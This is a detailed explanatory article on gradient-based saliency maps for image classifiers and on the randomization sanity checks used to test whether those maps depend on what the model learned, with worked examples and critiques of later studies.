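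Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, with many samples, neither explanation can change abruptly between nearby inputs. The limit on the rate of change is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, so doubling the noise halves the limit. This steadiness comes from the blurring and isn't evidence of how closely the blurred function resembles the model.

### Squaring the maps or taking their variance

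SmoothGrad-squared squares each map before averaging. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced, takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean:

$$E_{\text{SG}^2}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x+g_k)^2, \qquad E_{\text{Var}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(E(x+g_k) - E_{\text{SG}}(x)\big)^2$$

The first always equals the second plus the square of the SmoothGrad score. With many copies and σ = 0.1, three functions of one pixel give these scores:

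| Function and input | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, at any x | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| x + 0.04 sin(25x), at x = 0.5 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5), at x = 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

VarGrad gives the first function a score of zero although it is the steepest of the three, because its slope never varies. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, proved a general version of this. For a smooth function of one variable, the leading term of VarGrad is

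$$\sigma^2 f''(x)^2$$

and the remaining terms involve the second and higher derivatives. The gradient itself does not appear. Adding 3x to any of the functions in the table would raise its gradient by 3 and leave its VarGrad score unchanged. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map therefore marks a place where the model's sensitivity is changing, which need not be a place where the model is sensitive.

The proof assumes that the function can be differentiated several times. In a ReLU network the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would predict a blank map. Seo and colleagues answer that a smooth function can approximate such a network. The last row of the table shows a piecewise-linear case, where the variance comes from the jump in slope at a threshold that the noise can cross.

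Their analysis of SmoothGrad is less convincing. In one dimension, they expand it as

$$f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \dots$$

and conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, since the original gradient is still there with other terms added. But the added terms do the smoothing. In the sine example they cancel almost the whole wave, and the sum is the slope of the blurred function.

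Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prefer squaring because gradients of opposite sign can cancel in a plain average. In the two-pixel example, squaring makes the first pixel score higher at both noise levels, with 0.80 and 0.50 against 0.25 for the second. They also found support for squaring in tests that remove the highlighted pixels. But squaring discards the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also doesn't remove the dependence on the noise level. The threshold detector scores practically zero at 2% noise, 0.16 at 10% and 0.31 at 20%.

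### What the visual comparisons establish

The original evidence for SmoothGrad is mainly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent (the highlights stayed on the object) than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was sharper on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For photographs containing two kinds of object, they subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best.

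These comparisons are good evidence that averaging removes speckle and makes the maps easier to read, a reasonable goal for work that Smilkov and colleagues presented at a 2017 workshop on visualization for deep learning. The comparisons are weak evidence that the maps show what the classifier depends on. Averaging would remove the speckle whether it was meaningless or the classifier really depended on rapidly varying responses to scattered pixels. In the second case, the cleaner map would hide part of what the classifier does. Smilkov and colleagues asked for further evidence on the cause of the noise and for better ways to compare maps.

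In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue for the second case. They trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which was either ReLU or a version of it that bends gradually instead of at a sharp corner. The plain gradient showed less speckle when the bend was gentler. They measured speckle by a map's average spatial frequency, which is higher when brightness changes over shorter distances. For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient scored 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a smoothed activation (all scores here are multiplied by 10,000). SmoothGrad lowered the first score to 0.286 but barely changed the second, to 0.196.

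This is evidence that much of the speckle belongs to the function the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the drop from 0.390 to 0.286 as a measure of lost faithfulness, an "explanation gap". The plain gradient is perfectly faithful by this definition, and any method that smooths its map counts as less faithful. The measure does not show whether the discarded detail affected the classifier's decision or only its response to imperceptible changes. Testing that requires an experiment on the classifier itself.

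## The 2018 randomization tests: does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests that destroy what a classifier has learned and check whether its saliency maps change. One test uses random weights, and the other uses shuffled training labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map for a photograph of a bird looks just like the trained network's map, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

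This reasoning requires only a task and a change that matters for that task, so nobody needs to know the correct map. Someone debugging a network wants to know whether its weights are wrong, so a map that stays the same whatever the weights are is no help. Someone looking for odd training examples needs a map that depends on the training data. Adebayo and colleagues call a method's failure to respond to such a change an invariance, and they rule out the method only for tasks that need it to respond. A map that depends only on the picture and the network's architecture could still be used to answer a question about the architecture.

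The tests can count against a saliency method but cannot validate one, because a map that changes may still highlight the wrong pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the results, and Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, reports that the results disagree with those of tests that cover up parts of the image.

### Replacing the weights

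For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a widely distributed ImageNet classifier whose five top-ranked classes include the right one for 93.9% of test images. They randomized it in 17 steps, a procedure they call cascading randomization. They first gave random weights to the top layer, which produces the logits, and computed the saliency maps again. They then randomized the next block down while leaving the top layer random, and continued until they reached the layers nearest the image. In each block they replaced the filter weights, the biases (constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum) and the variables that rescale activations.

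After the first step, the network's predictions among the 1,000 classes are already no better than chance, because the random final layer combines the learned features at random. A method that explains the prediction should therefore give a different map from the first step onward.

The cascading test randomizes more layers at each step, so it is hard to tell how much each layer contributes to a change in the map. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer or block at a time, keeping the others at their trained values.

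The researchers repeated both versions on smaller networks. One was a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. Another had only fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and reached 98.7%. They also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

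### Shuffling the labels

The second test compares two trained networks, because networks with random weights aren't used in practice. For one of them, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the pictures, so the network could only memorize them. On new images it did no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes.

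They then compared its maps with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels. Only the second network had learned what distinguishes a 3 from a 7. A map that shows how a network connects pictures with labels should differ between the two. They ran this test only on the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, so it gives no direct evidence about a classifier the size of Inception v3.

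### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps numerically, because visual inspection is a poor way to decide whether two maps differ. Two of their measures are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the pixels' original scores and the other on their absolute values.

The result can depend on whether the correlation is computed from absolute values or signed scores. Suppose the trained network gives four pixels the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1, and the randomized network gives them 4, 3, −2 and −1. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the second pixel moves from last place to second and the third from second place to last, and the correlation is only 0.2. A heatmap of absolute values would look the same for both networks, although the second and third pixels each count for the class in one network and against it in the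 other.

The other two measures suit natural photographs, and the team used them for ImageNet. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps within small windows, here five pixels wide, and equals 1 for identical maps. The last measure is based on histograms of gradients, which here are changes in brightness across the map, not gradients of a logit. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. The correlation is high when the maps have similar outlines.

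To find out how unrelated maps score, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero for the plain gradient, and within 0.005 for integrated gradients and gradient times input. The highest value in any of these checks was 0.078, for the histogram measure on two noise images. Values well above zero therefore indicate a real resemblance. However, the randomization tests compare maps of the same photograph from different networks, and these checks don't establish how similar such maps should be.

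### Which methods passed

| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | It changed | Pass |
| Gradient times input | The outline stayed visible, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | The same | Depends on the measure |
| Guided backpropagation | It stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random | Fail |
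| Guided Grad-CAM | The same | Fail |

The two methods in the middle show why Adebayo and colleagues distrust visual inspection. After they randomized several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. The absolute scores were still high in much the same places, but their signs no longer agreed with the original. Whether this counts as a change depends on whether the user needs the signs. Sundararajan and Taly disputed the early results over both the signs and black pixels.

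Guided backpropagation failed more clearly, although the first reports exaggerated the failure. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that an error in the code had kept the maps identical when the lower layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues published a correction with their code, explaining that randomizing the lower layers does distort the map. Randomizing the higher layers still leaves it unchanged, and even with every weight random, the map looks very much like the input picture.

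The error matters for one example in the paper. Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and compared its guided backpropagation map with the map from a fully randomized copy. They describe the two maps as virtually indistinguishable. The code was wrong when lower layers were randomized, as they were here, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the results for the upper layers.

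Only two of the six methods in the table clearly failed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. These amount to one failure, since Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by a guided backpropagation map. The paper therefore doesn't show that most saliency methods fail, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they do. The abstract describes only "some" existing methods as independent of the model and the data. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails sanity checks.

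The broader claim has a basis in the earlier version, which found that the rank correlation for the gradient and integrated gradients dropped at first but then held up surprisingly well, especially as the middle blocks were randomized. It concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations in general. The later paper replaced it, using more measures and drawing a narrower conclusion. But the tests have no fixed cutoff, so even a "pass" for the gradient means only that its maps changed substantially.

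Sixt and colleagues later found more methods that failed. They ran the cascade on 200 images with two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small network. Most of the methods that failed, including several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, replace the gradient with their own rule during the backward pass. DeepLIFT also uses its own rule but passed, so most, but not all, of the methods they tested that alter backpropagation failed.

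### Where the outline comes from

An edge detector would give the same output throughout both randomization tests, since it uses neither weights nor labels. To see whether some saliency methods work similarly, Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph. Adebayo and colleagues suggest thinking of such methods as a kind of image processing, like edge detection or noise removal, that happens to run through a network.

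In gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline can come from multiplying by the input. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying the same picture by two sets of random numbers in place of the gradient. The two products still looked like the picture and like each other. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both gradients come from the same normal distribution centered on zero. The brighter pixel then gets the larger absolute score 93% of the time, so the picture remains visible despite the noise. When signs are kept, the brighter pixel gets the higher score only 50% of the time, because its large score is as likely to be negative as positive. This matches the table, where the outline remains but the signed correlation disappears.

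A linear model shows the same contrast in its simplest form. If f(x) = w · x, the gradient map is the weight vector w. Random weights turn it into white noise, so the gradient passes. The map from integrated gradients is a noisy version of the picture, because it multiplies the weights by the pixel values. For this map the paper gives the formula

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \frac{w}{2}$$

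The factor of one half in the paper's formula is a mistake. The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the path, so its average is w and the attributions are (x − x′) ⊙ w. With one pixel, w = 3, x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6. Integrated gradients assigns the pixel 6, as completeness requires, but the paper's formula gives 3. The extra factor appears if one also differentiates x′ + α(x − x′) with respect to x, which adds an α whose average is one half. The mistake does not affect the argument, because halving every score changes neither the picture nor the ranking.

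The plain gradient has no input factor, but it can still produce edges in a convolutional network. Adebayo and colleagues proved this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and an output l that adds everything up. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the border of the image, the gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

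So the gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In an area of uniform brightness, the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, some units switch off and the score changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let each unit compute −2 times its left neighbor plus 3 times its right neighbor, and let the row be bright (0.8) on the left and dark (0.2) on the right. In the bright area each unit computes −1.6 + 2.4 = 0.8, and in the dark area −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so all of these units are active. The last bright unit and the first dark one each compute −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 and switch off. From left to right across the edge, the gradients are

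$$\dots,\; 1,\; 1,\; 3,\; 3,\; -2,\; -2,\; 1,\; 1,\; \dots$$

The map marks the edge even though the weights are untrained. The opposite filter, 3 times the left neighbor minus 2 times the right, would miss this edge but mark one from dark to bright. New random weights can change how strongly an edge shows, but the scores still vary only near edges.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. But the example doesn't explain why guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient. Each unit here contributes to the total with a weight of 1, so the gradients passed back to the units are never negative. Guided backpropagation therefore has nothing to remove and gives the same map as the plain gradient. The two methods differ only when the layer above has negative weights.

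### Why guided backpropagation does not depend on the upper layers

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzed a network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of logits. Each convolutional unit takes a small patch of the image as input. In the backward pass, each active unit multiplies its filter by the signal that reaches it from the logit and adds the result to the map at the position of its patch.

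A unit is active when its filter w and the patch y have a positive dot product, which means that they point in roughly the same direction. The random filters point everywhere, but the ones that are active all lie on the patch's side. When the network adds them up, their sideways parts cancel and what remains is the patch. If the filter weights are normal with standard deviation c, the average contribution before any signal from above is

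$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The signals from above determine whether the patch stays in the map. Suppose four active units have similar filters, and their weights to the "cat" logit are 2, −2, 1 and −1. The plain gradient adds the filters with these weights, which sum to zero, so the patch disappears and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals and keeps 2 and 1, which total 3, so the patch stays. If the weights for "dog" are −1, 3, −3 and 1, the plain gradient again sums to zero, while guided backpropagation gives 4. The patch is a little stronger for "dog", but with many units the totals are about the same all over the image, and software rescales a map before displaying it. The result is nearly a copy of the photograph, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

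The copy is good only if there are enough filters for the averaging to work, and small patches need fewer filters. For a 3 by 3 color filter, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit takes the whole image as input, so the averaging needs far more units. On pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 such units produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters. The crisp pictures therefore come from deleting negative signals in combination with the small patches of a convolutional network.

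The proof does not carry over directly to trained weights, because they are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters let through only some patches. For example, the first layer responds mostly to edges, so the background fades from the copy. They also argue that different units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 send nearly the same picture back to the image, so combining them differently for each class has little effect. They support this last step with weight histograms for only two randomly chosen units, which is thin evidence by itself.

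Their experiments fit the argument better than the histograms do. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As more convolutional layers received their trained weights, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. Once all the convolutional layers had them, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers on top barely changed the map. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it "busby". The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed nearly the same. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 ImageNet images. The maps differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation.

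Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in other altered forms of backpropagation. One common rule, which a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation uses, passes on only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every signal in the same direction. A small example is the matrix

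$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two signals that start at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), become (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, rises from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.976 after a second multiplication and 0.997 after a third. The layers at the top of the network set the starting signal, but by the time it reaches the image they can affect only its overall size and sign. Negative entries can prevent this. For instance, a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the two signals at right angles however often it is applied.

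Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by starting the backward pass from two random signals and comparing the results at each layer. For nearly all the altered methods, the cosine similarity between the signals rose to at least 0.99. The maps these methods produced for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods without this problem. DeepLIFT's signals did not converge because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, its signals converged as well. Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation because it is not a linear operation, so they refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for that method.

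Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both groups in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that all these rules delete terms that would pull the backward signal away from the activations of the layer below, so the signal resembles the activations more closely at each layer and ends up resembling the image. Random weights do not disturb this process, because they point in all directions evenly. They predicted that the process would work less well with weights that favor some directions, and confirmed this on VGG-16 with the ImageNet validation images.

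They also tried removing weights from the upper layers instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps then lost much of their content. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the upper layers to some extent, because those layers must pass back enough signals to rebuild the picture, but random weights can do that about as well as trained ones.

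## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

If a saliency map stays the same after randomization, the method may be ignoring what the network learned. But critics have raised other possible explanations since 2018. The similarity measure may give high scores for trivial reasons, the picture may contain only one thing to highlight, or the randomized network may still do part of what the trained one did.

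### Signs and black pixels

In the workshop version of their randomization results, Adebayo and colleagues reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between integrated gradients maps from a trained MNIST network and maps from randomized copies. In June 2018, Sundararajan and Taly traced this number to the use of absolute values and the inclusion of black pixels, which score zero in both maps because the baseline is black.

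Rank correlation treats shared zeros as agreement. Suppose a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. In a large image the correlation is then about

$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5. For p = 0.8, roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST image, it gives 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4 rather than zero because both maps are multiplied by the same pixel values. To measure this effect, they multiplied the same digits by unrelated random numbers and got an average correlation of 0.424. The maps from the randomized networks were therefore about as similar to the originals as the shared pixel values alone would make them.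 With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

They made a similar point about the pictures. When they displayed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a digit 8 changed sign as the randomization proceeded. Ordinary heatmaps show absolute values, which hides these changes. The heatmaps are also all rescaled to the same brightness, which hides the shrinking sum of the attributions as the logit falls.

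The NeurIPS paper reported the correlation both with and without absolute values, which answers the complaint about signs. The complaint about black pixels applies more widely, because a similarity score means little without knowing what unrelated gradients would score on the same picture. Comparing a map with pure noise does not give that baseline, because the noise isn't multiplied by the input.

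Neither correction changes what a person sees in a heatmap of absolute values, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that displays need more work. They limited their claim to integrated gradients on MNIST. They said this experiment had not shown that attribution methods are untrustworthy, and that they were not claiming to show the methods are trustworthy.

### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

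Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even a perfect saliency method could produce matching maps for a trained and an untrained network. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight that digit, and the untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit's strokes. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centered object.

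They describe the problem in terms of causal inference. The task determines both which images the tester uses and what the trained network learns, so it confounds the comparison between a trained and an untrained network. They therefore propose averaging the change in the map over all the tasks an image might come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

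Here E(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network.

For one such task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally common, a whole digit is twice as likely to come from digit recognition, so digit recognition gets a weight of 2/3 and the new task gets 1/3. The guided backpropagation map hardly changes for digit recognition but changes clearly for the new task, so the average change is not zero and the method counts as sensitive to the model.

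They also built pictures with several objects. In one set, a digit appeared with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another set, each picture paired an object from one group of five ImageNet classes, such as an espresso, with an object from a second group, such as a baboon. The label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 classifier reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from an untrained network and one without the extra training highlighted both halves.

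These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to a model, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs. The averaged criterion is easy to meet because a change on one task can be enough, whereas someone debugging an ImageNet classifier needs the map to respond on that classifier's own task. Yona and Greenfeld also did not test networks in which only the upper layers were random, where guided backpropagation failed. Training on the new tasks may have changed the lower filters, which guided backpropagation does depend on.

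The evidence is example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging. They are concerned that both methods pass on better-chosen tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Noise and what the randomized network still does

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Using three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches of each photograph that scored highest in the saliency map, one after another. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the plain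 gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than those three.

Part of their explanation concerns the structural similarity index. For two patches A and B, it is the product of two factors. One compares the patches' mean scores and equals 1 when the means match. The other is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{c + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

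where c is a small constant. Binder and colleagues proved that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 0.04 and c is 0.0009. A covariance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 0.51, and a covariance of zero gives 0.01. A program that ignored the photograph and the network, and returned fresh random numbers each time, would therefore get nearly the best possible result. They proved similar statements for rank correlation and squared distance.

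Noise in a real method's maps also helps it pass. If two maps have a correlation of 0.6, adding independent noise to each, with the same variance as the maps, lowers the correlation to 0.3. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so some of the gradient's success may come from the speckle.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely. They split the network into untouched lower layers φ and randomized upper layers g:

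$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta\big)$$

where θ stands for the random weights. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, such as one on the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of upper layers can make the output respond to it. That pixel should score about zero both before and after randomization.

Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose ten units have an activation of 5, ten others have an activation of 1, and a unit in the layer above sums them with random normal weights centered on zero. If the strong group contributes a positive amount, the weak group contributes more only about 6% of the time. Regions with strong activations, such as the outline of a fish, will therefore usually dominate the map even when the upper layers' weights are random. The theorem covers only a single unit. Binder and colleagues use examples and measured activations to support extending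 it to whole networks.

Architectures with skip connections preserve even more, because a skip connection copies a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. When the researchers randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 network, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, so a map that stayed much the same was correct. This problem affects the test that randomizes one layer at a time more than the cascade, which starts by randomizing the layer that produces the logits.

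These arguments explain why some similarity is legitimate, particularly in absolute scores. But Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes even in an intact trained network, which these arguments do not fully justify. The occlusion test may also favor guided backpropagation, because blurring mainly removes the edges and texture that the method marks. A comparison with a plain edge detector would help settle this, but Binder and colleagues do not report one. They acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion too, because it relies on partly altered images.

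They still accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the test as a yes-or-no check for an effect, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps changed.

### Text classifiers and object detectors

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared an Inception image classifier with BERT, a language model they further trained to label sentences as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. For images, the structural similarity to the original explanations after randomization was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. For text, the explanations changed in both versions, and their median similarity to the originals was close to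 zero.

The difference comes from how the method scores words. BERT represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. The software scores each token by adding up the attributions of all the numbers in its list, and positive and negative values largely cancel. The input factor also varies little from token to token, whereas in a photograph it varies with brightness and so reproduces the picture.

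Kokhlikyan and colleagues used different main measures for text and images, which makes the contrast between the two look larger than it is. Signed rank correlation was close to zero for both. The averages cover only ten examples. Randomization also made the image network's output vary more sharply, which made the numerical integral less accurate, so some of the change in its maps may be numerical error.

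Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both to three detectors. They scored the maps for 15 images on six visual criteria, such as whether a randomized detector's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7.

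| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation applies its special rule, so the method gives the plain gradient and its score of 7 can't be credited to that rule. The Faster R-CNN maps had a checkerboard pattern that kept their structural similarity high even when the pattern shifted.

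The paper states that all the methods pass the model randomization test, but elsewhere describes Faster R-CNN as failing it. The shuffled-label test covered only a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and no method failed it. Because the study used few images and subjective scores, it is better evidence for repeating the test on each architecture than for any particular detector being easy to explain.

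### Repairing the test or the map

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Both had appeared in an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps.

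Entropy is one way to measure complexity. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the total score and high when the score is spread evenly. If four pixels hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If each holds 25%, it is 2 bits. A program that always returned random numbers would have the same complexity before and after randomization, so it would no longer rank first. However, the measure is based on the assumption that a good explanation becomes more complex when the network loses what it learned. A map that went almost blank could therefore count as a failure even though it had changed completely.

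Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the maps instead and produced ones that do go almost blank. Their method computes gradient times input for every class and makes the classes compete for each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All other pixels get zero. For an image that the network labels "cat", the rule works like this:

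| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Fox | Score in the final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In a randomized network, every class is equally likely to win a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel stays in the map at 1/k for k classes. Counting both positive and negative wins, the chance is about 2/k if the scores are independent, which is 0.2% for ImageNet and 20% for ten digits. More pixels stay in a trained network's map because the pixel scores roughly add up to the logit, and the chosen class has the largest logit. Each class also tends to concentrate its score on a limited set of pixels, so classes compete for fewer pixels.

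Their examples are consistent with this. On the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, the map became almost blank when any layer was random, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. On an MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, the competition removed the visible outline of a 3. Applying the competition to layer-wise relevance propagation also removed much of the bird.

The competition makes the map depend on the model, but the surviving pixels may not be the important ones. In the table, the second pixel contributes 2 to the cat logit but still gets zero because it contributes more to "dog". That is reasonable if a user wants to know why the network chose cat over dog, but misleading if they want to know what raised the cat logit. Gupta and Arora looked at examples and judged their maps comparable in quality to the ordinary ones. They ask for less disruptive tests because randomizing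 a layer or shuffling every label changes the network drastically.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use the test

Two recent papers study different kinds of network, and both use measures other than randomization tests for their main comparisons. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed an image classifier whose output is a sum of contributions from separate patches. They score its maps by adding or removing patches in order of importance and tracking how the class probability changes.

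Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, cite the 2018 paper among work on the reliability of explanations, but they report no randomization score in their main tables. They evaluate new saliency methods there by removing pixels, by checking whether the maps fall on the object, and by measuring how much the maps change under small changes to the image. Guided backpropagation is one of the strongest older methods on these measures. On VGG-16, its highest-scoring pixel was on the object in up to 88.7% of the pictures, compared with 79.7% for integrated gradients and 93.8% for the best new method.

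The two papers show that guided backpropagation is still used despite failing a randomization test, and that a method can fail the test and still locate objects well. Two papers are too few to establish how common the test is today.

### What a failure and a pass each justify

When a method fails the test, the tester can conclude that, for that network and kind of picture, its maps do not show what the randomized layers had learned. This conclusion is justified only if the tester confirms that the network's predictions changed, states whether the comparison takes account of the signs of the map values, and knows how similar the maps would be if they shared only the input factor. The best-supported case is guided backpropagation on ImageNet classifiers. Its maps stay largely the same when randomizing the upper layers reduces the predictions to chance, and there is a mathematical explanation.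 The maps therefore cannot be used to debug the upper layers, though they may still help someone find the object in the picture.

The randomization test result for integrated gradients depends on whether the signs of the attributions are kept, so it is sensible to keep them and not to treat a visible outline as evidence of what the network learned.

A pass justifies much less than a failure does. Random noise can pass, and so can a program with a serious error. Suppose a program returns the plain gradient for "dog" whenever a user asks about "cat". New weights or shuffled training labels would change its maps as much as they change correct gradient maps, so the program would pass both tests while explaining the wrong class.

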